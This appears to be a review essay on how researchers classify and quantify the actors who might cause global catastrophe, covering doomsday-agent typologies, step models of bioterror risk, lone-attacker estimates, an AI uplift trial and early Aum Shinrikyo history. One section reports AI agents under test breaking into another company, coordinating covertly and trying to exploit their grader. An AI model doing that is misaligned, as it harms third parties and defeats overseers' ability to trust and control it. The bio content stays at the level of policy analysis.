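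Terror and error may also need different remedies. Torres mentions "moral bioenhancement", a proposal to use drugs or genetic engineering to increase empathy and the sense of fairness. This might reduce terror if it worked, but Torres sees no apparent connection between good character and avoiding mistakes. Studies have linked higher general intelligence to fewer accidents, so Torres suggests cognitive enhancement might help with error.

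One act can also involve both terror and error. Torres describes a "catastrophe button" that an agent presses for a limited purpose but that does far more damage than the agent wanted. A state that hoped to subdue its rivals with nuclear missiles would have to guess how many it could launch without causing a nuclear winter that drove humanity extinct. If it guessed wrong, its act of terror would cause human extinction by error.

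### The doomsday button

To find out who might cause human extinction on purpose, Torres imagines a future in which everyone on Earth has access to a "doomsday button" that would kill everyone, including the person who pressed it. Torres infers that anyone who knowingly pressed it would have to be both suicidal, in the sense of placing little value on their own survival, and omnicidal, meaning that they want every other person to die.

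Few agents meet both conditions. Suicide bombers accept their own deaths, but usually so that their group will survive. Most terrorists have political goals that require people to survive. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. States usually want to survive as well. If North Korea's leaders are rational, they have good reason to avoid an all-out nuclear exchange, because the crop failures that followed would make it harder for them to control large territories.

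This reasoning rules out most states and political terrorists only as deliberate causes of extinction. They could still cause it by accident. They could also aim for what Torres calls a stagnation risk, a permanent and severe reduction in the quality of life, which a worldwide dictatorship might bring about. An actor need not be suicidal or omnicidal to want that.

Even extinction does not require an actor who wants both to die and to kill everyone. A man who wanted to be the last person alive would not be suicidal, but humanity would still end with him. Other actors might kill nearly everyone without wanting to. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which a robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining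 fails and most of humanity dies. The company's leaders wanted to survive and needed somebody left to bargain with, so they would not have pressed a button that killed everyone.

Critch and Tsimerman nevertheless classify this as intentional omnicide. They follow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who kills many others while trying to murder one person has murdered them all. Under Torres's distinction, the wider catastrophe would be an error. The classifications differ on the same facts because Critch and Tsimerman's depends on whether anyone meant to kill, while Torres's depends on whether anyone meant to cause a catastrophe.

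### Five kinds of agent

Torres lists five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe if they had the means:

| Agent | Possible motive | Catastrophe it might cause |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Almost any goal that humans stand in the way of | Extinction, or a permanent loss of human potential |
| Idiosyncratic actors, such as school shooters | Revenge for a personal grievance | Extinction or the collapse of civilisation |
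| Ecoterrorists | Saving other species from humanity, or undoing industrial society | Extinction or the collapse of civilisation |
| Religious terrorists | Belief that the world must be destroyed to be saved, or a wish to impose religious law everywhere | A devastating war or a lasting tyranny, and perhaps extinction |
| Rogue states | Defending or expanding their territory and power | A permanent worldwide dictatorship |

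Torres knew of no notable religious group that had been both suicidal and omnicidal, though some had been one or the other. The extinction entry in that row therefore describes a group that Torres thinks could emerge.

The list mixes several ways of classifying agents. "Superintelligence" refers to a kind of mind, "state" to a kind of organisation, and "ecoterrorist" to a kind of belief, so one agent can fit more than one category. Marvin Heemeyer, who attacked his town with an armoured bulldozer, is listed as an idiosyncratic actor, but he also believed God had asked him to do it. Four months later, in the *Bulletin*, Torres gave a similar list that left out states and included negative utilitarians, who want to minimise total suffering. Torres never claimed that the list of five was complete, and it works better as a set of prompts for an investigator than as a count of the dangers.

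### Aims and motives

In 2023 Torres added a typology based on what agents are trying to bring about. It has four possible aims:

- killing a large part of the human population
- destroying civilisation
- starting global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

Torres calls these aims "largely orthogonal" to motives, meaning that we usually can't infer much about an agent's aim from its motive. Two people may both be horrified by the loss of wild species, but one might want humanity to die out while the other wants only industrial society to end. People can also want extinction for very different reasons, such as hatred of humanity, concern for other species or a wish to end all suffering. Aims still depend partly on motives, because someone who cares only about ending suffering has little reason to start a war that leaves survivors in misery.

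Someone trying to talk a person out of violence needs to understand the person's motive, while someone trying to predict which weapon the person would want needs to know their aim. Torres suggests that an eco-anarchist who wants civilisation to collapse would avoid a weapon that would also destroy the environment. Governments might use such pairings of aims and weapons to focus counter-terrorism work. But attackers have to use what they can get, and Torres gives no case in which such a pairing correctly predicted an attacker's choice.

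Torres accepts that the four aims can overlap, although many dangerous agents have only one as their ultimate goal. An agent may also pursue one aim as a step towards another, for example by starting a war in the hope that it will kill everyone.

None of this covers agents who contribute to a catastrophe without aiming at one. To include them, Torres proposes combining the framework with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which concerns responsibility rather than intention.

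### How people become dangerous

Torres's typologies describe people who already have dangerous wishes. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, asks how people come to have such wishes. He thinks Bostrom paid too little attention to the properties of the apocalyptic residual, and warns against imagining it as a fixed list of people. He compares it to the richest 1%, whose membership changes every year. In his view, the important question is which experiences turn someone into a member.

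In his main answer, Ćirković proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of the real residual, both among their followers and among people they drive to despair. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. Years later, she picks up a radio message from another planet and invites its inhabitants to invade the Earth.

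If Ćirković is right, the close surveillance that Bostrom considers could backfire. He fears that it could gradually create totalitarian conditions, which would radicalise more people and so seem to justify still more surveillance. He recommends limiting the spread of totalitarianism and trying to deradicalise people. He hopes this would at least buy time, even if it did not reduce the residual to zero.

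There is little evidence for the effect. A novel can suggest a hypothesis but cannot show how common something is, and Ćirković gives no figures for how many would-be mass killers totalitarianism has radicalised. Many millions of people have lived under totalitarian governments without wanting humanity to die. Even in the novel, totalitarianism is not the only route to that wish, since Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire radicalised by environmentalist ideas. A proper test would compare how often people from different societies come to hold such wishes.

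Ćirković proposes studying both people and technology. For technology, he suggests mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that researchers can identify dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He presents both proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework.

Torres also expects the number of dangerous people to grow. Climate change and the loss of species could cause food shortages, migration and war, and the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer has found that apocalyptic beliefs tend to arise when societies are under extreme stress. If so, worse conditions could produce more extremists even if human nature stays the same.

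Torres goes further and argues that knowing a group's beliefs can help predict when it will be most dangerous. For example, Torres expects more apocalyptic excitement in 2076, roughly the year 1500 in the Islamic calendar, and cites the Iranian Revolution and the seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca, both in 1979, when the year 1400 began. But the revolution had succeeded by February, and the year 1400 did not begin until November. Only the seizure of the mosque fits the date closely, and one event is weak support for a forecast a century later.

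### The risk of publishing

Research on people who want to destroy the world could give someone harmful ideas. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a 2018 article in *Futures*, Torres discussed this risk in research on dangerous agents, and asked in the title whether this was "an unavoidable but dangerous topic".

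Some of the danger is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea increases the risk even though the idea is already public. An essay that matched ideologies with weapons might suggest a weapon to an extremist, and detailed portraits of past attackers might attract imitators. But attackers already know their own motives, while the people who screen laboratory staff or investigate threats usually do not. Publishing research on warning signs therefore seems easier to justify than publishing on which weapon would suit which attacker, although Torres's work contains some of both.

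### Artificial intelligence as tool or actor

Artificial intelligence is hard to place in either framing. Torres, who counts a superintelligence as an agent, complained in 2016 that researchers usually treated it as a technological risk. A superintelligence that seized a nuclear arsenal would be the agent, using the weapons as its tools.

The doomsday-button test works badly for such a machine, even though Torres considers superintelligence the greatest long-term threat to human survival. The test requires an actor to be suicidal and to want people dead, but the machine could kill everyone without having either trait. It could survive after every human had died, and it could kill people for some other purpose. Torres repeats a well-known example in which a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible kills people to use the atoms in their bodies.

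Superintelligence is also the one agent that researchers had already examined closely. They had argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that many goals would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. These arguments concern the agent's behaviour rather than its hardware, and they help to explain how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster. This supports Torres's view that agents are worth studying, but it also qualifies the complaint that nobody had studied them. Torres recognised this, warning of a "hardware bias" that led scholars to neglect human agents in favour of intelligent machines.

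A friendly superintelligence might still make a fatal mistake. Torres doubts that greater intelligence guarantees fewer serious errors, because humans, not less intelligent species, caused climate change. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that cognitive enhancement would make people less accident-prone. Both could be true if more intelligent agents make fewer mistakes but have the power to make much larger ones.

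Critch and Tsimerman show how much the single label "AI" can cover. They sort scenarios in which AI is involved in killing nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intended to kill:

- *Nobody:* machines come to dominate the economy and politics, it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food, and most people starve.
- *States:* automated defence systems respond to small border violations with ever larger attacks, until a world war kills almost everyone.
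- *Institutions:* a company such as the one with the vaccine fights its own government.
- *Individuals:* a small group uses AI assistants to carry out a wish to kill.
- *AI itself:* the intention belongs to the machine.

One actor-based classification has five categories and puts each scenario in the first that fits, so the last contains only cases that none of the human categories covers. A list organised by technology might cover all five with one entry, although a treaty between states would do little to stop a small group.

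*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes six kinds of catastrophic AI risk along seven dimensions instead of giving each a single label. Intent and the entity involved are separate dimensions, so an analyst can record that an AI system caused some harm without assuming that the system, or anyone else, intended it.

An incident in 2026 shows why starting from the actor is useful. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, though no human wanted them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

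A search for malicious people would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and knowing that the technology was AI does not explain why the agents did it. Their reasons were hard to establish even afterwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the early explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR's later report linked the attack to the agents' efforts to learn how to exploit the system that marked the test. The investigators had to rely on one of the models involved to search the records, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

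METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. The Decoder reports that it also wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Investigators cannot rerun a human attacker's decisions or inspect everything that shaped him. Motives may therefore be easier to study in AI systems than in people, if developers give investigators access.

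### Wishes, numbers and success

A typology lists the kinds of agent that might want to cause a catastrophe, but not how many of each kind there are or how likely they are to succeed. Torres suggests that idiosyncratic actors may be the most numerous kind, but gives no count. A category with ten members gets one row in the table, the same as a category with ten thousand, and the smaller group may be more dangerous if it runs a state weapons programme while the larger one has only hand tools.

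The doomsday button also removes nearly everything that makes an attack difficult. A real attacker might need money, skill, helpers and years of secrecy, and could lose interest or have second thoughts at any stage. Torres thinks that the two students who carried out the Columbine school massacre in 1999 would plausibly have pressed such a button. But being willing to press a button in one moment is weak evidence that someone would work towards the same result for years. The thought experiment could also miss people who would never press the button but might help to build a dangerous weapon if each of them did only a small part of the work.

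No one can run the test either, so researchers have to infer the answer from diaries, speeches and past violence. A survey of people who have said they want everyone dead will include some harmless people who were joking or looking for attention, and it will miss some dangerous people who had good reason to keep quiet.

Torres hopes that advances in psychology, or technologies that decode brain activity, might one day identify people at risk of this kind of violence. Even a very accurate test would mostly flag harmless people if it were used on everyone. Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, and a test correctly identifies 99% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a population of eight billion, it would flag about 7,900 dangerous people and 80 million harmless ones, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be dangerous. A laboratory that used the same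 test on 500 job applicants would wrongly flag about five, few enough to interview individually.

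## Models and expert estimates of who would cause a catastrophe

To estimate risk from a list of dangerous actors, researchers must also estimate how many actors of each kind there are, how many would try to cause a catastrophe, and how often they would succeed. Several researchers have attempted this for biological attacks, where possible attackers range from a lone student to a government with its own laboratories.

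### A chain of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater biological danger comes from the many people with few resources or from the handful of well-resourced actors. In their model, an actor starts with an intention and must complete N steps to cause a biological event, and failure at any step ends the attempt.

The model makes two assumptions about an actor's power (roughly, the resources it can bring to the task). First, the chance of passing a step follows a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve, so the chance is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply over a middle range, and levels off near certainty for strong ones. Second, power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. If the exponent is 2, for example, actors with ten times as much power are a hundred times rarer.

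Let x be an actor's power, and let the number of actors with that power be proportional to x^(−α). Let s(x) be the chance that such an actor passes one step. If the steps are independent, the expected number of successful actors with power x is proportional to

x^(−α) × s(x)^N

Although the first factor makes a weak perpetrator more likely, because there are so many weak actors, the second favours strong actors more with every added step. *Who Should We Fear More* therefore concludes that the perpetrator of a biological event would probably be a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

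A particular curve shows how quick the change can be. Take s(x) = x^k / (x^k + c^k), where c is the power at which an actor passes a step half the time and k sets how steep the curve is. The expression above then peaks at actors who pass each step with probability 1 − α/(kN), as long as kN is larger than α. Otherwise it is highest for the weakest actors of all. With α = 2 and k = 1, the results are:

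| Number of steps | Chance that the most likely perpetrator passes any one step |
|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | As low as it can be: the weakest actors are the likeliest source |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 90% |

Nobody knows the real values of α and k for biological attacks, so the table shows only the direction and the possible speed of the change.

### One state and 100,000 individuals

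An example with two kinds of actor helps separate technology from motive. Suppose one state passes each step with probability 0.9, and each of 100,000 individuals passes each step with probability 0.1. After N steps, the expected number of successes is 0.9^N for the state and 100,000 × 0.1^N for the individuals. The last column below shows the expected number for the individuals if only 100 of them, or one in 1,000, are willing to try.

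| Steps | State | 100,000 individuals | 100 willing individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

If all 100,000 individuals try, they and the state are equally likely to cause a catastrophe when 9^N = 100,000, or at about 5.2 steps. The individuals are more likely to cause one if there are up to five steps, and the state is more likely to if there are six or more. If only 100 individuals try, the chances are equal at about 2.1 steps.

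In this example, technology determines the number of steps, and motive determines how many people try. A change in one can offset a change in the other. Adding one step cuts the individuals' expected successes by 90%, as does persuading nine out of ten would-be attackers to give up. The extra step would cut the state's chance of success by only 10%.

The example also assumes that the state is certain to try. If there were only one chance in 1,000 that it would, and one individual in 1,000 was willing, the two would again be equally likely culprits at 5.2 steps. The likely culprit depends on how willing each kind of actor is compared with the other, which is a separate matter from how worried anyone should be. With six steps and the same low willingness, the state would be the likelier culprit, but its chance of causing a catastrophe would be only about one in 2,000.

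An average success rate can also mislead. Suppose that, out of 100,000 individuals, one in ten could pass every step and the rest could pass none. The success rate for each step, averaged over everyone, would still be 0.1, but 10,000 individuals would succeed however many steps there were. Sandberg and Nelson's model partly addresses this problem by giving actors different amounts of power, so that someone who finds one step easy is likely to find the next one easy too.

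### When one step is much harder

When some steps are harder than others, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step limits actors most. Suppose 100,000 individuals each have a 50% chance of completing each of four steps and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the fifth. On average, about 0.6 of them would succeed. That number would rise to 10 if the four easier steps were certain to succeed, and to more than 3,000 if the fifth were as easy as the others. A defender who can protect only one step should therefore protect the hardest, and Sandberg and Nelson stress that attackers must not be able to bypass it.

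In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued that by far the hardest step in designing a new organism that could cause a global catastrophe is learning how it would spread outside a laboratory. In his view, nobody can calculate this from the organism alone, because it depends overwhelmingly on the surroundings, and finding out by experiment would be slow and expensive. He estimated that this step is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the earlier ones.

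If that is right, it rules out most of the actors people worry about. Individuals and very small groups lack the resources for the work. Well-meaning scientists are very unlikely to do it by accident, because it takes many rounds of design and testing, and someone must decide to start each one. States have the resources, but Montague thinks they mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. This leaves ideologically driven organisations that can pool the resources of many members; his example is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. He does not expect AI to change this, because the obstacle is a shortage of data about the world, which more intelligence would not supply.

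Montague uses an argument about technology to support a recommendation about actors. He thinks restricting access to laboratory tools would achieve little, since any organisation able to complete the hardest step could easily evade the restrictions. He recommends that intelligence agencies look for the traces a large secret programme leaves.

Montague presents his paper as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says placed most of the danger with numerous weak actors. But the main result in their abstract is that powerful actors pose most of the danger, and that weak actors do so only when few steps are needed. The two papers are therefore closer than he suggests, though he adds a reason to expect that the steps will stay hard.

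He bases his estimate of the difficulty on general principles rather than measurement, and it applies only to new organisms. He treats known ones as less dangerous because doctors already understand them. He classes the escape of a natural pathogen from a laboratory as a problem of laboratory safety, so his conclusion that accidents hardly matter does not cover that case. He also accepts that farms may be an exception, because their conditions are more uniform than those in the wild.

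### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025) interviewed biology and biosecurity experts for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Many of them thought that no single barrier blocks every bioterrorism attempt today, and that removing any one barrier would not guarantee success. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, and wanted to know what the results of AI safety tests imply about the risk to society. His report estimates the chance that a "lone wolf", meaning an individual or a group of up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation, will deliberately cause an epidemic. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model has six parameters:

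- the number of people of a given type
- the share of them who could make a suitable virus in a laboratory
- the effect of police and other safeguards that would stop some of them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%
- the number of deaths if it did, which he puts at about 2.5 million

Capability and willingness have separate parameters, so a reader who disagrees about one can change it and leave the other alone. Righetti gives values for three types of people, both as things stand and for a future in which AI systems can coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack:

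| Type of person | Number | Able to make a virus, now | Able, with AI | Would try each year, per million able, now | Would try, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Other science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When we multiply these central values, PhDs in laboratory biology make up about half of the expected attempts now, but only about a tenth in the AI scenario, where science and engineering graduates make up about 70%. The shares change if we account for people whom the authorities would stop, but the direction of the shift does not. Sandberg and Nelson predicted this shift for a chain that becomes easier, although everyone in Righetti's model is fairly weak compared with a state.

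In the table, willingness also changes with the technology. Righetti doubles the rate at which the two less specialised groups would try in the AI scenario. Without that increase, the expected number of attempts in that scenario would be somewhat over half as large. The increase resembles Torres's argument that some people would become dangerous only once a suitable weapon was within reach.

Overall, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or from about 1.5% to nearly 10% over a decade. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, or to about 50,000 if AI also helped attackers discover new viruses. Righetti assumes throughout that nobody adds further safeguards.

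Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the yearly chance runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help, and from 0.15% to 13% with it. He asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to review the model and give their own figures. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3% for the AI scenario. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's model and evidence, so their estimates were not independent of his.

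These figures concern catastrophes well short of extinction. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would kill about 0.03% of the world's population, and the top of Righetti's 90% range is 10 million deaths. Anyone using his work to estimate existential risk would also have to estimate how often such an epidemic could grow hundreds of times worse, and whether the lone attackers who could start an ordinary epidemic could also start one that severe.

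### Testing novices in a laboratory

Several of Righetti's numbers are matters of judgement because there is almost no suitable evidence, but researchers can test one of them directly. They can give some novices an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete the same laboratory work. This is more informative than testing an AI system with biology questions. Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that question-and-answer tests leave out hands-on skill. Such tests also do not show whether a beginner would know what to ask, or could apply the answer over weeks of work.

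A chatbot may well be more useful than a search engine. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that typing a question and receiving a combined answer is starkly different from having to find the pieces separately and probably failing.

Hong and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial, with independent judges, in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge. One group could use leading AI models from mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off, and the other had only the internet. The researchers describe it as the largest public trial of its kind.

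Of the novices with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without it. A later analysis that pooled the separate tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of plausible values included no effect.

The result bears on one condition of Righetti's scenario, that a randomised trial finds AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus of a certain complexity. On counts of four and five, a standard 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better. The participants and tasks did not match Righetti's condition exactly, but the actual trial makes it unlikely that the models it used produced a 10-point gain among people like these.

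The trial is much weaker evidence about what AI can do now, because developers have released far more capable models since mid-2025 and people have had more practice using them. It also studied novices, so it doesn't estimate how much AI would help someone with a relevant PhD. Righetti expects AI to double such a person's chance of success. The trial couldn't measure willingness either, since the volunteers were not trying to hurt anyone. A trial can improve the estimate of who is able to attack, but estimates of who would try still rest on a few historical cases and on judgement.

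### Dividing the risk among actors

Righetti leaves out states and larger groups. An informal estimate from 2026 covers them as well, and divides up the risk of a biological catastrophe that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity:

| Source | Range | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning scientists, by accident | 1–10% | About 5% |
| State weapons programmes | 5–25% | About 15% |
| Attackers outside government | 65–95% | About 80% |

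Its writer warns against taking the numbers literally and says they come largely from intuition and rules of thumb. The numbers also exclude AI systems that act on their own goals, which the writer thinks could matter more than all three human sources combined.

The estimate seems to contradict Sandberg and Nelson, who expect the perpetrator to be powerful. The difference arises partly because the forum writer thinks technical difficulty has kept biological terrorism rare and mostly ineffective so far, but that AI could make it much easier. If an attack took fewer or easier steps, weak actors would pose most of the risk in Sandberg and Nelson's model too.

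Motive explains another part of the difference. Sandberg and Nelson begin their chain with an actor who already intends harm. The forum writer thinks that a state is unlikely to release a catastrophic biological weapon on purpose, even if it has developed one, and compares the chance to that of a deliberate nuclear attack. The writer is only partly reassured by the argument that the disease could come back to kill the state's own citizens, because some governments have pursued highly transmissible weapons anyway. Accidental or unauthorised releases account for more than 80% of the 15 percentage points assigned to states, which leaves at most about 3 points for deliberate use by a government. In the example with one state and 100,000 individuals, the state would have a high chance of passing each step but little willingness to start.

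The categories also differ, because a rich organisation with trained scientists counts as "outside government", the third row of the table, but could be highly powered in Sandberg and Nelson's sense. Montague also expects the danger to come from outside government, but from organisations of this kind. The forum writer and Montague could therefore agree on the third row and still recommend different policies. The forum writer favours making dangerous work harder for poorly resourced people, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, while Montague thinks such screening misses the actors who matter.

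How far states would hold back from biological weapons is uncertain. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports no evidence that any state programme directly tried to develop or use a biological weapon that would pose an existential risk, but it warns that the logic of deterrence could give states a reason to do so if politics became less stable or the treaty banning biological weapons broke down. A war between great powers could add to the pressure. Germany used biological weapons against animals in the First World War, and Japan used them to cause an epidemic in China in the Second. Estimates based on how governments behave in peacetime may therefore understate the risk from states when these weapons would be most tempting.

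Opinions about which actor is most dangerous have also followed the news, while the underlying biology has not changed in the same way. Bergen's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), a history of what he calls hype about the subject, describes how worried US vice president Dick Cheney became about a chemical or biological attack after 11 September 2001. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts gave a 50% chance that someone would carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. After the US government declared in 2017 that competition between great powers had returned, some analysts argued that states deserved more attention again.

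Experts may disagree even when they use a common method. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Because such attacks are rare, past events provide little evidence of which expert was right.

### Too much attention to the lone attacker?

Hersman and Nelson (2026) have since argued, in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, that AI companies and the groups around them focus too much on one model of the threat, the lone terrorist with a virus, and neglect states and terrorist groups. Rebecca Hersman formerly directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

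Part of Hersman and Nelson's complaint is about technology. Making a chemical weapon or an explosive involves different steps from making a virus, so a safety test for one is a poor guide to the others. They say some companies publish tests for pandemic risk but give no details about whether the same models could help with chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They also think a person who uses AI to plan a smaller attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a system that reacts only to the worst threats could miss the warning signs.

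The rest of the complaint is that governments hold secret intelligence on hostile states and groups, while companies hold records of suspicious behaviour by their users. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearances could look at both. A company working alone may test for the lone attacker partly because that actor is the easiest to imagine without secret intelligence.

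Righetti focuses on lone attackers for a different reason. They are among the actors least able to succeed today, so AI could make the largest difference to them. He does not claim that they pose the greatest total danger, and says other threats need their own analysis. The distinction matters for policy. Suppose a state programme carried a 2% yearly risk that AI did not affect, while AI raised the yearly risk from lone attackers from 0.15% to 1.0%. The state would be the larger danger, but only the lone attackers would give a developer a reason to restrict its model. Hersman and Nelson would answer that AI does help other actors, for example by showing them how to evade export controls.

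Al Mauroni, a writer on weapons of mass destruction, is sceptical for another reason. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he challenges those who warn of AI-assisted attacks to name an existing terrorist group with both the capability and the intention to make such a weapon. He doubts that an angry loner would choose a long and difficult biological project when guns are easy to get, or would keep it secret for long enough. He also sees little reason for states to want a novel weapon, since those with biological programmes already have older weapons that would do. He would rather spend money on intelligence about particular actors and on laboratory security than on regulating AI models. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) similarly complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios "hijack" policy on unconventional weapons.

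His challenge is a useful test of any claim that an attack is likely soon, but it is less useful for ruling out attackers whom nobody has identified. Outsiders may learn a group's name because groups usually recruit, raise money and make demands, but a scientist acting alone may do none of these. Righetti's examples of lone wolves include Bruce Ivins, an American government scientist whom investigators suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters.

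Ivins's case also shows why "lone attacker" can be too broad a category. Participants in a discussion held by the US National Academies distinguished insiders, who already have access to materials, knowledge and skills, from lone actors, who may have none of these. They also worried about people who join a laboratory with harmful intentions. In Righetti's table, an insider is more likely to be in the first row and a lone actor in the third. The two need different safeguards, since a chatbot filter does little to stop an employee who already knows how to do the work.

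### Estimates by technology

The best-known estimates of existential risk have rows for technologies and other hazards, and none for kinds of actor. Ord gave his in *The Precipice* in 2020, for the following hundred years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100, discussed their reasons and revised their figures. These are some of the results:

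| Cause | Ord (2020), existential catastrophe | Tournament experts (2022), extinction | Tournament superforecasters (2022), extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 in 30 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 6% | 1% |

The columns measure slightly different things. Ord's estimates include a permanent collapse or a lasting dystopia, while the tournament's cover a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The tournament figures are medians, so they need not add up. They also predate the release of ChatGPT, so they don't reflect knowledge of today's AI systems.

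All three columns rank AI first, but their figures differ widely. The experts' estimate for engineered pathogens was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Even a small estimate can be hard to defend. Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, and the blog series *Exaggerating the risks* objects that he offers no meaningful argument for a figure that high. The fossil record suggests that disease rarely drives mammals extinct. Ord answers that this record is no longer a reliable guide, because modern life has changed in ways that may have raised or lowered the risk. His critic accepts that there have been changes in both directions, but does not think that uncertainty about them supports 1 in 10,000.

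A natural pandemic begins without anyone planning it, so it matters little that its row names no actor. The omission matters far more for engineered pathogens, because Ord's 1 in 30 could come mainly from accidents, government programmes or small groups, and the figure does not show which. Combining it with the best guesses in the 2026 estimate by actor would give about 1 in 600 for well-meaning scientists, 1 in 200 for states and 1 in 40 for attackers outside government. These numbers are only illustrative, because the two estimates use different definitions and both are very uncertain. If the shares for scientists and attackers were swapped, the total would still be 1 in 30, but laboratory safety would deserve far more of the money.

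The row for AI already contains an assumption about the actor. Ord's figure is for unaligned AI, so it does not cover every way people might use AI to cause a catastrophe. If a small group used an AI system to help make a virus, the disaster would fit better in the row for pathogens. A table organised by technology needs a rule for such cases, or it will count some twice and omit others. A table organised by actor would also need one, for example for a state employee who attacks without orders.

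Governments have also used tables organised by technology. A 2006 US assessment of bioterrorism mainly produced a ranking of 28 biological agents by expected deaths. According to a review by the National Academies, the Department of Homeland Security ranked the agents because officials elsewhere in government had told it they expected a ranked list. The assessment included terrorists' decisions, but as probabilities that its makers supplied in advance.

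The reviewing committee objected that an intelligent attacker's choice should be an output of the analysis rather than an input, because attackers respond to what defenders do. If the government stockpiles a treatment for the agent at the top of the list, an attacker who learns of this may choose the second one. Counting the deaths that the treatment would prevent if the attacker used the first agent would then overstate its benefit. The size of the error would depend on whether the attacker had the skill to switch and cared which agent they used.

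## Ideological aims: case histories of groups and rulers

Whether an attacker cares which weapon to use depends on the purpose of the attack. Some attackers get their purpose from an ideology, a shared set of beliefs about what is wrong with the world and what people should do about it. Their ideology might explain whom they choose to harm, what losses they will accept, and why they keep trying after repeated failure, none of which a list of technologies explains.

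The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is a common test case because it had money, trained members and a belief that the world was about to end.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder was Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine who later took the name Shoko Asahara. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Gerteis (2008) reports that at its peak the group claimed more than 25,000 members in Japan, Russia, Germany and the United States. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle describes many of Aum's recruits as young people from the professional classes who disliked the values of Japan's boom years.

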